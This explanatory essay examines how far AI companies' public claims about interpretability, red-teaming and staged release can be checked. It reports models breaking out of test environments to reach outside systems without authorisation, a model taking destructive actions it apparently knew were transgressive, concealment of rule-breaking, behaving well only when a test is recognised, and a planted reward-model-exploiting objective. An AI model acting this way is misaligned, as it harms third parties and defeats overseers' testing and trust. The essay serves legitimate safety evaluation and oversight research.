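# Interpretability, red-teaming and staged release as public evidence of AI companies' safety, and how far it is checked

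## What AI companies promise, and what it means to check a promise

AI companies cite interpretability, red-teaming and staged release as evidence that they handle their most capable models with care. The most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time are called frontier models. A few American companies build many of them: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose research arm Google DeepMind develops Gemini; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now belongs to SpaceX. Nvidia, best known for the chips that much of the industry uses, also trains models and has joined the industry's latest safety pledge. Users, investors and legislators hear these companies' safety claims, but almost none of them can look inside a model or a company to check them.

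Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Training produces a network of billions of numbers that no engineer wrote, so even the developers cannot simply read off why a model gave a particular answer. Red-teaming means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, to find weaknesses. The attackers may be the company's own staff, outside specialists or other AI models. Staged release means making a model available in steps, by user group, function or model size. A company might begin with a few vetted customers, watch what goes wrong and widen access later.

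AI companies make most of their claims about these practices in three kinds of document that they write themselves. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests and safeguards. A risk report gives the company's argument, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies have also made joint pledges with governments, and three of these contain most of the promises that outsiders can check companies' conduct against.

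### The joint pledges of 2023, 2024 and 2026

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and eight more companies followed in September. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies "commit to internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security. They undertake to develop a detailed red-teaming regime, drawing on independent experts, for all major public releases within scope. Where relevant, the testers are to look at:

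- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons;
- the finding and exploiting of software flaws;
- the use of tools, including control of physical systems;
- a model's capacity to copy itself;
- bias and discrimination.

The promise on interpretability is much less specific. Companies agree to advance ongoing safety research, "including on the interpretability of AI systems' decision-making processes", but they don't commit to an amount of research, a deadline or a use for the results. They also agree to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. It should cover the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies need to publish findings about dangerous capabilities only as far as is responsible.

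A scope clause limits the commitments to models more powerful than the company's most advanced model at the time, so they don't cover a weaker model released a month later. The list does not include staged release or any rule about what a company must do when its red-teamers find something serious. The commitments still gave outsiders a fixed text, and researchers later scored companies on how well they had kept to it.

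The second pledge filled part of that gap. Sixteen companies from several countries, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If mitigations could not keep a risk below its threshold, the companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They were more guarded about outside scrutiny. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its own framework, so a company can keep that part of the pledge by disclosing that it involves none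 of them.

The third is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the earlier pledges, did not sign.

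The Accord has four layers. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces most of their wording. First, each company is to run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as its developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team makes sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls operate as intended. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors oversees the other three layers and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

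Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly on standards and acknowledged that lawmakers might eventually write the measures into law. For now, the Accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. None of its four layers names interpretability, red-teaming or staged release. The companies had promised particular safety work in 2023, but in the Accord they promised to have people oversee whatever safety work they choose to do.

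### Activities, results and limits

These texts mix three kinds of promise that need different evidence. A company can promise an activity, as in the 2023 commitment to red-team. It can promise a result, as the six signatories did in 2026 when they promised to ensure that their models do not hack. Rating a danger as "low" in a risk report is a similar claim. Or it can accept a limit on its own conduct, as the Seoul signatories did when they named a condition under which they would not deploy a model.

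A promise to carry out an activity, such as red-teaming, is the easiest kind to keep, because doing it is almost entirely up to the company. The company brings in some experts, gives them access and writes up the exercise. The 2023 text sets no minimum for the number of testers, their hours or their access, and no standard that the model must meet. A company that releases a model without fixing a serious flaw its red-teamers found has still kept its promise to red-team.

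Incidents in 2026 showed that a company can carry out a promised activity without achieving the result it is meant to support. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from evaluation environments and then accessed third-party systems without authorisation, Mascellino writes, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models under test reached beyond their test environments. All three companies had pledged in 2023 to test their models, and these incidents happened during testing. Activity promises are still useful, because nobody learns much about a model's dangers without the activity, and whether it took place is fairly simple to check, though confirming that it did is little evidence that the model is safe.

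Promises of results commit a company to more, and are harder to judge because somebody has to define the result and measure it. In the Accord, "unintended" presumably refers to what the company intended, which outsiders may have no record of. A confirmed break-in would show that a company had failed to ensure what it promised, but a year without known break-ins would not show that it had succeeded, since some may go unnoticed.

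A limit can be the most informative of the three, because the company names in advance a situation in which it would give up a product and the income from it. But the promise is tested only if that situation arises. Under the Seoul commitments, the company itself also sets the threshold and judges whether its mitigations are good enough, so a company close to its threshold has an obvious reason to redefine it.

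### Five levels of checking

Promises of any kind can usefully be sorted into five levels of support: stated, documented by the company, tested from outside, examined from inside by an independent body, and enforceable by an authority. The table shows the claim "outside experts tested this model" at each level.

| Level | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | A company representative makes the claim in a post, interview or pledge | Who the experts were, what they tried, whether the test took place |
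| Documented by the company | A system card identifies the testers, the model version, the time and access they had, and their findings | Whether the company left out unwelcome findings |
| Tested from outside | The testers publish their own methods and results, free to include bad news | Whether the company released the version they tested, and what it did about their findings |
| Examined from inside by an independent body | Outsiders read the test records, question staff and compare both with the public claim | What the company may cut from their report, and whether anything happens if the claim is false |
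| Enforceable by an authority | A legal duty covers the test or the claim, and a regulator or court can demand records and impose a penalty | Whether the authority has the skill and the will to act |

The step from the second level to the third depends on the tester's independence, which is easy to claim. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, describes how that independence can fail. A developer hires a firm, the firm agrees to a narrow scope, and customers mistake its favourable report for a broad endorsement. If the same firm helped to design the controls, its objectivity is also in doubt. A reader therefore needs to know what the testers left out and who decided that.

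Outside tests have another weakness that no contract can fix. A model may recognise that it could be in a test, which is called evaluation awareness, and this can change how it behaves. Even a competent and honest tester may therefore accurately report behaviour that the model would not repeat in ordinary use. Access to internal records helps somewhat, because an examiner can then compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use.

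The top level, unlike the others, concerns power more than knowledge. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen's list includes measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks to the people they affect, a duty to fix deficiencies and clearly assigned responsibilities. A safety claim is best supported when it is both independently examined and enforceable. A court may be able to punish a false claim that no independent body has ever examined, and an examiner with full access may have no means of making the company act.

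By this measure, the 2023 and 2024 pledges mainly commit companies to the second level, which is publishing their own reports and frameworks. The Accord could take them to the fourth level if the auditors get real access, but none of the three reaches the fifth.

### Is the 2026 Accord useful or empty?

One argument for the Accord is that little existed before it. Desai calls it an encouraging development in an industry where companies have largely evaluated their own technology. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, told reporters "this is a start", and Amodei, another signatory, said much the same. David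 Sacks, an adviser to Trump, went further, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Another argument is that the earlier pledges had no equivalent of the third and fourth layers, which send an outsider's findings to directors who do not run the safety teams. An executive who wants to ignore a bad result then has to do so with the board's knowledge.

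The critics' main complaint, made by Wheeler (2026) in *Trump's ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, is that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai argues more specifically that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of vastly different rigour. Schellman sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is plain from the text of the third layer. Others think the whole approach is mistaken. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, holds that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks.

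Both sides can be right, since they are largely answering different questions. An audit of uncertain scope may well improve a company's conduct, but it is much less useful as public evidence. Under the fourth layer, the auditors' reports go to a board committee, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish them. Unless the company or the auditor publishes them anyway, outsiders will have only the company's word that an audit took place and went well.

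On 3 December 2026 the six companies and the administration's AI task force added deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced access agreements with outside evaluators.

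The dates address part of the criticism. From 1 January anybody can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But all five items on the list are activities, so a company could complete them on time without making any model safer. The schedule also sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

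## Interpretability research: how it works and what it adds to a release decision

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the model updates. Activations change with each prompt, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Anyone who has the weights, including the developer, can record all the activations for any text, but working out what they mean is hard.

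Trying to understand a language model through its single neurons, the units that do much of the computing, mostly fails. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, Amodei recalls that Anthropic's researchers could make sense of some neurons, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. This is probably because of superposition. A model can hold more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many numbers, and the directions overlap slightly. Researchers therefore look for these directions rather than studying neurons one at a time.

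### Four tools for reading activations

A linear probe tests whether the activations contain one piece of information. To build a probe for harmful requests, researchers collect harmful and harmless prompts, record the activations for each prompt and fit a weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The total should be high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Running a probe takes very little computation, so a company could apply one to every conversation. But somebody has to decide beforehand what to look for and supply labelled examples. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

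A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a large sample of a model's activations, and it has two halves. The encoder turns each list of activations, x, into a longer list of feature strengths. For feature i it computes fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where training sets the numbers wᵢ and bᵢ, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the features. It multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction, dᵢ, and adds up the results, plus a constant, to give a reconstruction, x̂. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

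loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second term penalizes the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty pushes most features to zero, leaving a few active ones to reconstruct each token's activations.

Suppose a model had only two activations, 3.0 and 0.2, and the autoencoder had one feature for each, with directions of length 1 and λ = 1. (A real autoencoder has far more features than activations.) Three possible settings give these losses:

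| Feature A | Feature B | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.20 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.04 | 3.0 | 3.04 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.29 | 2.5 | 2.79 |

The perfect reconstruction in the first row has the highest loss, and the last row has the lowest loss possible. An encoder reaches this minimum by subtracting 0.5 from each activation, which turns 3.0 into 2.5 and 0.2 into a negative number that ReLU sets to zero. The result is simpler to read, but it understates the first activation and drops the second, even if the second was the one that mattered for safety.

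Steering tests whether a direction affects what a model does. While the model produces an answer, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its activations, or hold a feature at a chosen strength. If strengthening a feature they think stands for French makes the model switch to French, they have causal evidence for that label. They can also subtract the direction to suppress a concept. Too little steering has no visible effect and too much produces gibberish, so the result can depend on the strength the researchers choose.

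An attribution graph traces how features combine to produce one answer. Researchers run a prompt, list the active features and estimate how much each one raised or lowered later features and the final word. If a feature has strength 2 and each unit adds 0.4 to a later feature, the link between them has a weight of 0.8. Removing the weakest links leaves a diagram that a person can follow. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Researchers can test the diagram by suppressing one of these features and checking whether the answer changes. Each graph covers a single prompt, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found only a small number of such circuits, by hand, out of what may be millions.

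### Golden Gate Claude

Until 2024 most published work on sparse autoencoders used small models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. The smallest had about 1 million features and the largest about 34 million. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any one token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. Amodei nevertheless later wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in this model.

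Some of the working features were very general. One became active at a misspelled variable in three programming languages, but not at the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers forced it to a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. Other features corresponded to deception, flattery, scam emails and biological weapons. In one test the researchers told the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer, and turning it up to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and state that it could not forget.

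The work became famous for a feature representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Holding this feature at ten times its maximum activation made the model describe itself as the bridge. Two days after the paper came out, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) introduced a public version of the model with the feature turned up. This version stayed online for 24 hours.

Users could now see that Anthropic had located a concept inside a model and could control it. Willison (2024), in a blog post named after the demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude*, called it "absurdly fun and weird". When asked to name a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate". The technology podcast Hard Fork made a larger claim in its description of the episode *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024), calling the experiment "a major breakthrough" in understanding how language models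 work.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" showed that the method worked on a large model and that more computing power lowered the loss predictably. Its list of features was probably incomplete by orders of magnitude, and Templeton and colleagues warned that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". The paper could not have informed the decision to release Claude 3 Sonnet, because Anthropic had released that model eleven weeks earlier.

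### An audit for a planted objective

With the bridge, the researchers could start from a concept they recognised, but a safety check has to find a fault that nobody has described in advance. Anthropic tried this in March 2025, when Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model an unwanted aim and asked four teams to discover it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

The aim concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the language model on invented documents about systematic errors in those scores, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the errors. The model also exploited errors that this second stage had left out, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models and not just a list of habits.

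The four teams knew neither the aim nor how the researchers had planted it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, much as a customer can, and it failed. A month later, Amodei described an exercise of this kind and wrote that several teams had succeeded and that some had made productive use of interpretability.

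The experiment is good evidence that access matters. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents related to the planted aim. If a model picked up an aim by accident, its training data might contain no such documents. The teams also knew they were looking for a fault. Before a real release, nobody knows whether there is one, so a useful check must also avoid false alarms about sound models.

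### Interpretability in system cards

Six months later, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (September 2025) reported similar work on a model that the company was about to release. Investigators examined whether the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. They used invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by giving it a chance to delete incriminating files when nobody is keeping a log.

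The investigators first compared the final model with an early version from partway through training. Features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity had grown most in these scenarios. The investigators then assembled 14 directions that might be connected with recognising a test. Ten were autoencoder features. They obtained the other four by subtracting one set of activations from another, such as those for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". Finally, they suppressed each direction while the model worked through 100 scenarios.

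With nothing suppressed, the model took no misaligned actions. Suppressing some directions raised the rate, usually to 1–5% and at most to 8–9%, while suppressing others left it at zero. Suppressing ten random features equally strongly produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model was not enough to cause them. The older Claude Sonnet 4, with nothing suppressed, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. The effect of suppression varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research the rate rose from zero to a few percent, and in a test about financial crime it stayed at zero.

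Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. Reading transcripts could not have established this. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test, but it deleted them once the investigators suppressed a direction linked to testing. Anthropic also discussed the possibilities that a direction might combine recognition of tests with something like ethical restraint, or that the steering might have damaged the model's reasoning. The investigators had tried different steering strengths to find the one with the largest effect that left the model coherent, so the 8–9% figure is not a forecast of misbehaviour in ordinary use or an upper limit on it.

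Anthropic released the model and judged that it was very likely "one of the most trustworthy systems yet released". In response to the finding, it called for more realistic tests and recommended making white-box audits, which examine a model's internals, a standard part of evaluation before release. It was also reassured that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than Sonnet 4, even in the most effective of these experiments. This comparison does not establish how often a model would have to misbehave for the company to hold it back.

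White-box work then became a regular part of Anthropic's cards. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has separate subsections on measuring the model's unspoken awareness of being tested, on suppressing that awareness, and on finding signs during training that the model was taking its grader into account. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, the autoencoder's features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Overview*, a companion summary, describes how features of this kind were active while earlier versions of the model covered up rule-breaking, which makes it less likely that the cover-ups were clumsy mistakes. Anthropic did restrict access to Mythos Preview, but because of the model's skill in cybersecurity.

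Two cards from June 2026, both for models that Anthropic released, contain findings that sound more alarming. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. If that reading is right, giving the model more rules may not fix the problem, because ignorance of the rules isn't the cause. In Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found internal representations that appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, though with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

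In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low" for Mythos 5.1 and its more heavily safeguarded counterpart, Fable 5.1. It attributed the change to disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, such as incidents in which Claude models reached outside systems without authorisation. Interpretability findings did not prompt the change. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

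Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the reasoning behind the rating, and its case on misalignment rests on eight claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. White-box results can influence the rating, but they are only part of the alignment assessment, which is one of several arguments for the claim.

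The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 made the white-box check more systematic. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated audits. A judge then scores, from 1 to 10, how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects to something the model did, and 43% of transcripts reached it. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, since the suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 had supplied such an estimate. If awareness makes a model more careful, a good test result overstates its safety, but if it makes the model treat the test as a game, the result might understate it.

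Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts Anthropic's verdict that the risk from misalignment is still low. But he complains that such verdicts are "ultimately a function of vibes", because the company gathers a great deal of data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a line. On biological risk, he asks what higher number would have crossed it. The same question applies to the white-box scores, because a score of 43% cannot count for or against a release until someone specifies what score would be too high.

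In these cases, interpretability research accompanied release decisions but didn't visibly change them. It may have had more influence earlier. A developer who finds a suspicious feature halfway through training can change the training, which will make the finished model look better. Outsiders can't give a company credit for that unless it publishes both the finding and the correction.

### How far the tools can be trusted

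In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published discouraging results for sparse autoencoders. They tested the autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, wording that aims to get around a model's safeguards. An ordinary linear probe trained on 4,046 examples was nearly perfect, even on types of jailbreak absent from its training examples. A probe limited to a single autoencoder feature was much worse. With about 20 features it fit the training examples, but it still did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

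The team then gave a linear probe the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and the probe did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts. The autoencoder was evidently discarding information about harmful intent. Reconstruction error is therefore a practical problem for safety work, because searching the features cannot reveal information they leave out.

A sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct its input well without learning good features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of those features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at spotting faults in datasets,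 a task where Smith and colleagues had found autoencoders helpful.

Templeton and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about probes. They could not interpret the directions their probes found, and steering with those directions mostly failed. But they had built each probe from only the one or few examples they used to pick out a feature, whereas the Google DeepMind team had thousands. Together the results suggest that a probe is better at detecting a known danger when there are plenty of examples, while an autoencoder is more useful when nobody yet knows what to look for.

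This is also the best reply to the critics of autoencoders. The investigators of Sonnet 4.5 found the "fake or suspicious content" feature by comparing two versions of the model, without starting from labelled examples, and steering experiments then gave them reason to take it seriously. Smith and colleagues don't expect autoencoders to transform the field, but they see promise in using them to investigate mysterious failures, and they cite the hidden-objectives audit as an example. Their result doesn't count against interpretability as a whole, since the linear probe that outperformed the autoencoders is also an interpretability tool.

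Another objection is that detecting a problem does not prevent it. A company can find signs of concealment inside a model and release it anyway. It can also train the model until the signs disappear, which might remove the concealment or might only teach the model to conceal in a way the tool misses. Amodei's answer is to use interpretability as a doctor uses an MRI scan, to diagnose, treat and then scan again. But the second scan is informative only if the model was not trained to pass it. A company that wants to rely on this check needs to keep some of its measurements out of training and say beforehand what it will do if they show a problem.

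### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's methods are closer than the argument over sparse autoencoders suggests. After its negative results, the Google DeepMind team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. It recommended linear probes for monitoring that takes little compute, and turned to comparing models and studying models deliberately made deceptive. Anthropic continued to use autoencoders, but in its Sonnet 4.5 investigation it combined them with comparisons between versions, subtracted directions and steering.

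OpenAI has worked on similar tools. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4 (*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). OpenAI has since agreed to let Goodfire, an interpretability company, assess its work from inside. Amodei urged both rivals to put more resources into the field. He disclosed a commercial interest, writing that Anthropic hoped interpretability would give it a unique advantage with customers who need explanations.

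Paper counts are a poor way to rank the three companies, because a company can publish excellent research and ignore it when deciding on a release. Anthropic's practice of putting internal findings in its system cards is more useful to outsiders, who can compare what the company found with what it did. The practice also exposes Anthropic to criticism that a more secretive company would avoid. The public knows about the transgressive actions of Mythos 5 because Anthropic looked for the internal signs and reported them. The Google DeepMind team deserves similar credit for publishing evidence against a method it had invested heavily in.

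### Amodei's goal for 2027

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal is due in less than a month if "by 2027" means before the year begins, or at the end of next year if it means before the year ends.

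To show that it had met the goal, Anthropic would need a list of the problems that count, the share of them that its tools catch and the rate of false alarms. The public evidence falls well short of this. In the hidden-objectives audit, the successful teams also had the training data. In the cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview, the features helped to explain conduct that was also visible in the model's behaviour, which is useful but different from detecting a hidden problem. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". A few incidents in cybersecurity tests also made the company much less certain about its models, which should not have happened if its tools could already detect most problems reliably.

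Use of interpretability tools has advanced much faster than proof that they are reliable. In early 2025 Amodei could describe only experiments in using them to find faults in models. By late 2026 Anthropic was applying white-box scoring, which draws on a model's internals, across the automated audits of a flagship model. Anthropic could settle much of the question of reliability by planting many different faults in some models, leaving others without planted faults, and publishing how often its investigators were right about each.

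### What an outsider needs to repeat the work

How far outsiders can check an interpretability claim depends on what the company gives them. They can use a paper to check the reasoning and mathematics and to try the method on another model, but not to confirm the original result. Templeton and colleagues left out the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and the units on some of their graphs, partly for commercial reasons, and nobody outside Anthropic could record that model's activations.

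Open weights remove this obstacle. The Google DeepMind team used a Gemma model that anyone can download and autoencoders that the company had already released, so a university group with modest computing power can repeat the work and challenge it. But the group's findings may not apply to the much larger closed models that raise the most serious concerns.

For a closed model, an outsider needs access to the internals. To repeat the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, for instance, an examiner would need:

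- the early and final versions of the model;
- the autoencoder, or enough recorded activations to train a new one;
- the test scenarios and the rules for scoring them;
- the means to steer the model, and a free choice of directions and strengths;
- permission to publish an unwelcome result.

Without these, white-box findings stay at the second level of checking, documented by the company. Outside testers usually have less access to the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, assessed how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. It based its published summary on API access, which lets a tester send prompts and receive outputs, and on some information from Anthropic. An ordinary API does not return activations, so a tester with that access cannot repeat any of the white-box measurements in the card.

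## Red-teaming: who attacks the model, and what a passed test shows

Red-teaming needs much less access to a model than interpretability does, because an attacker can learn a lot by sending prompts and reading the replies. The practice comes from military war games and cybersecurity, where organisations hire people to attack their defences. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or security background knew about it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

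### One exercise, step by step

A company testing whether strangers could use its new model to break into computer networks first defines the threat: who the attacker is, what skills and equipment the attacker has, and what harm matters. This choice limits what the exercise can show, since a good result on break-ins is no evidence about fraud or weapons. Microsoft's red team, which has tested more than 100 of the company's products, works from a written scheme of threats. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how the team imitates real attacks on whole products, which can expose weaknesses that a test of the model alone would miss.

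Next the company recruits attackers whose skills match the threat and decides which version of the model they will attack. Training produces many snapshots, and the one released to the public may not be the one tested. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards. Testing a model without safeguards shows what it could do for someone who got past them, but measuring how hard they are to get past requires testing the model with them in place. Either result alone can mislead. Claude Opus 5.5, tested without the finished product's extra safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared it with, but Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the safeguarded model.

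The attackers then try to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. They provide tools, time and repeated attempts, because a model that fails with poor tools might succeed with better ones. Anthropic's biology trials of Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, show how difficult this can be. Teams of experts used the model on demanding research tasks, and on one task no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams had significant trouble with the software around the model, so the low scores may understate what it could contribute.

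Someone also has to decide which answers count as successful attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on Anthropic's safeguards against weapons questions, an automated grader checked whether each answer covered a minimum number of topics from a list of what a good answer would include. It also considered technical depth and concrete steps. Vague answers count as successful attacks when the minimum is low, but a high minimum may exclude partial help that an expert could use.

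Even a clear score can be disputed. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with the second tier of its harmful-manipulation threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to measure the model properly and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are fair, but the company knew before the test that the targets were simulated, and it would presumably have found a low score reassuring.

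If the attackers succeed, the company can retrain the model, change its standing instructions (the system prompt), restrict who may use it, or add a classifier (a separate program that screens requests and answers). Some fixes protect only some users. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and it largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service. That change does not protect people who use the models through another company's app. Anthropic was also working on a training fix for future models.

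A retest should repeat the old attacks and add new attackers, since a fix may block only the wordings that the first group reported. Finally, the company publishes its results. It has good reason to withhold working attacks, but it can safely publish the number of attackers, their hours, the model version and the number of successes. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some headline results depend on internal test systems, large computing budgets or model configurations that outsiders cannot obtain. It added that this is common at other companies too, and that Anthropic disclosed more about model comparisons and about test material leaking into training data than OpenAI and Google did in the cards it reviewed.

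### Who does the attacking

A company's own staff know the model best and can attack every snapshot as it appears. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. But staff may share the designers' blind spots, and their employer wants to release the model.

Outside experts bring skills that a company may lack. For GPT-5, OpenAI brought in SecureBio to test for biological risks, Pattern Labs to test for hacking, and several other groups. A company usually chooses its outside testers and can decline to invite them back, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. Payment may add to the pressure, although unpaid testers also depend on the company for access.

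Public contests attract many more people and a wider range of ideas. But the most dangerous attackers have little reason to take part, since a criminal group with a working attack may earn more by keeping it secret than by claiming a prize. Contestants also usually attack the product with its safeguards in place, so their failed attacks reveal little about the model underneath.

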